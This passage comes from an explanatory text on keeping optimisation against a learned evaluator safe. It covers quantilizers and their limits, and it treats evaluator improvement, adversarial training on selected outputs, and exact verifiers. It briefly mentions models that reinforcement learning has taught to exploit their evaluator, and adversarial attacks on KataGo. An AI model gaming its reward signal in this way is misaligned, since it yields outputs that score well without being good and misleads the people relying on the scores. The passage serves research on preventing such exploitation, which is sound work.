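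A system can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 outputs from π₀ and returning one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. The bound still holds exactly, because an output y appears 10,000 · π₀(y) times among the draws on average, and the system returns any particular draw with probability at most 1/100. It therefore returns y with probability at most 100 · π₀(y).

By the same argument, any rule that returns one of 100 independent draws from the base distribution has the same guarantee, including best-of-100. But no policy with this cap on each output's probability has a higher average proxy reward than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's average proxy rank is 0.995, compared with 0.990 for best-of-100, but approximating it as described above takes 100 times as many draws.

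The guarantee has important limits:

- The base distribution must itself be safe. If reinforcement learning has already taught a model to exploit its evaluator, its ordinary outputs include the exploits.
- The harm must depend on the output alone. If an attacker learns which outputs the quantilizer prefers and prepares for them, those outputs may become more harmful than they were under the base distribution.
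- The factor can multiply over a series of decisions. Suppose harm requires two bad actions in a row, each of which has an independent one-in-1,000 chance under ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately could take each with probability one in 10, so harm becomes 10,000 times as likely.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to find solutions much rarer than q, since the cap applies to good outputs as well as bad ones.

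### Improving the evaluator

The remedies so far work around the evaluator's errors, but developers can also reduce those errors by improving the evaluator. Training it on more of the usual comparisons helps, though with quickly diminishing returns. This reduces errors caused by too little data but not those caused by the raters. Coste and colleagues found that more data and larger reward models added to the gains from an ensemble, so developers can combine these methods.

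People can find more of the errors that search exploits by labeling the outputs it selects than by labeling random ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets the evaluator's highest score. A random sample of 100 outputs has only about a 10% chance of including one. If people instead label the winners of 100 searches, each of which picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, about 63 will be worthless. The developer can then add these examples to the training data, retrain the evaluator and search again.

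Such *adversarial training* deals with errors the search has already found. Yu and colleagues argue that listing every way to exploit a reward model is intractable, because it is much easier to collect good responses than to anticipate all the bad ones that might score well. The KataGo defences had this problem, since further training of the attackers produced new versions of the cyclic attack that worked.

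An exact check, where one exists, can eliminate false positives. For example, a computer can test whether three points form an isosceles triangle or whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong candidates, the system was right 78% of the time with ten candidates and could not get much higher with more. If the verifier accepted no wrong candidates, the system would be right 96% of the time with ten, and drawing more would bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

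A learned evaluator is still useful alongside an exact check. If the check is slow, the system can test candidates starting with those the evaluator scores highest and return the first that passes. Overrated candidates then waste some computing time but don't affect whether the answer is correct.

Exact checks don't remove errors in how the task is stated. AlphaEvolve's tiling score, for example, covered only some grid sizes. Nobody knows how to write an exact check of quality for an essay or a piece of advice, so the system still depends on a learned evaluator or a human judge for those tasks.
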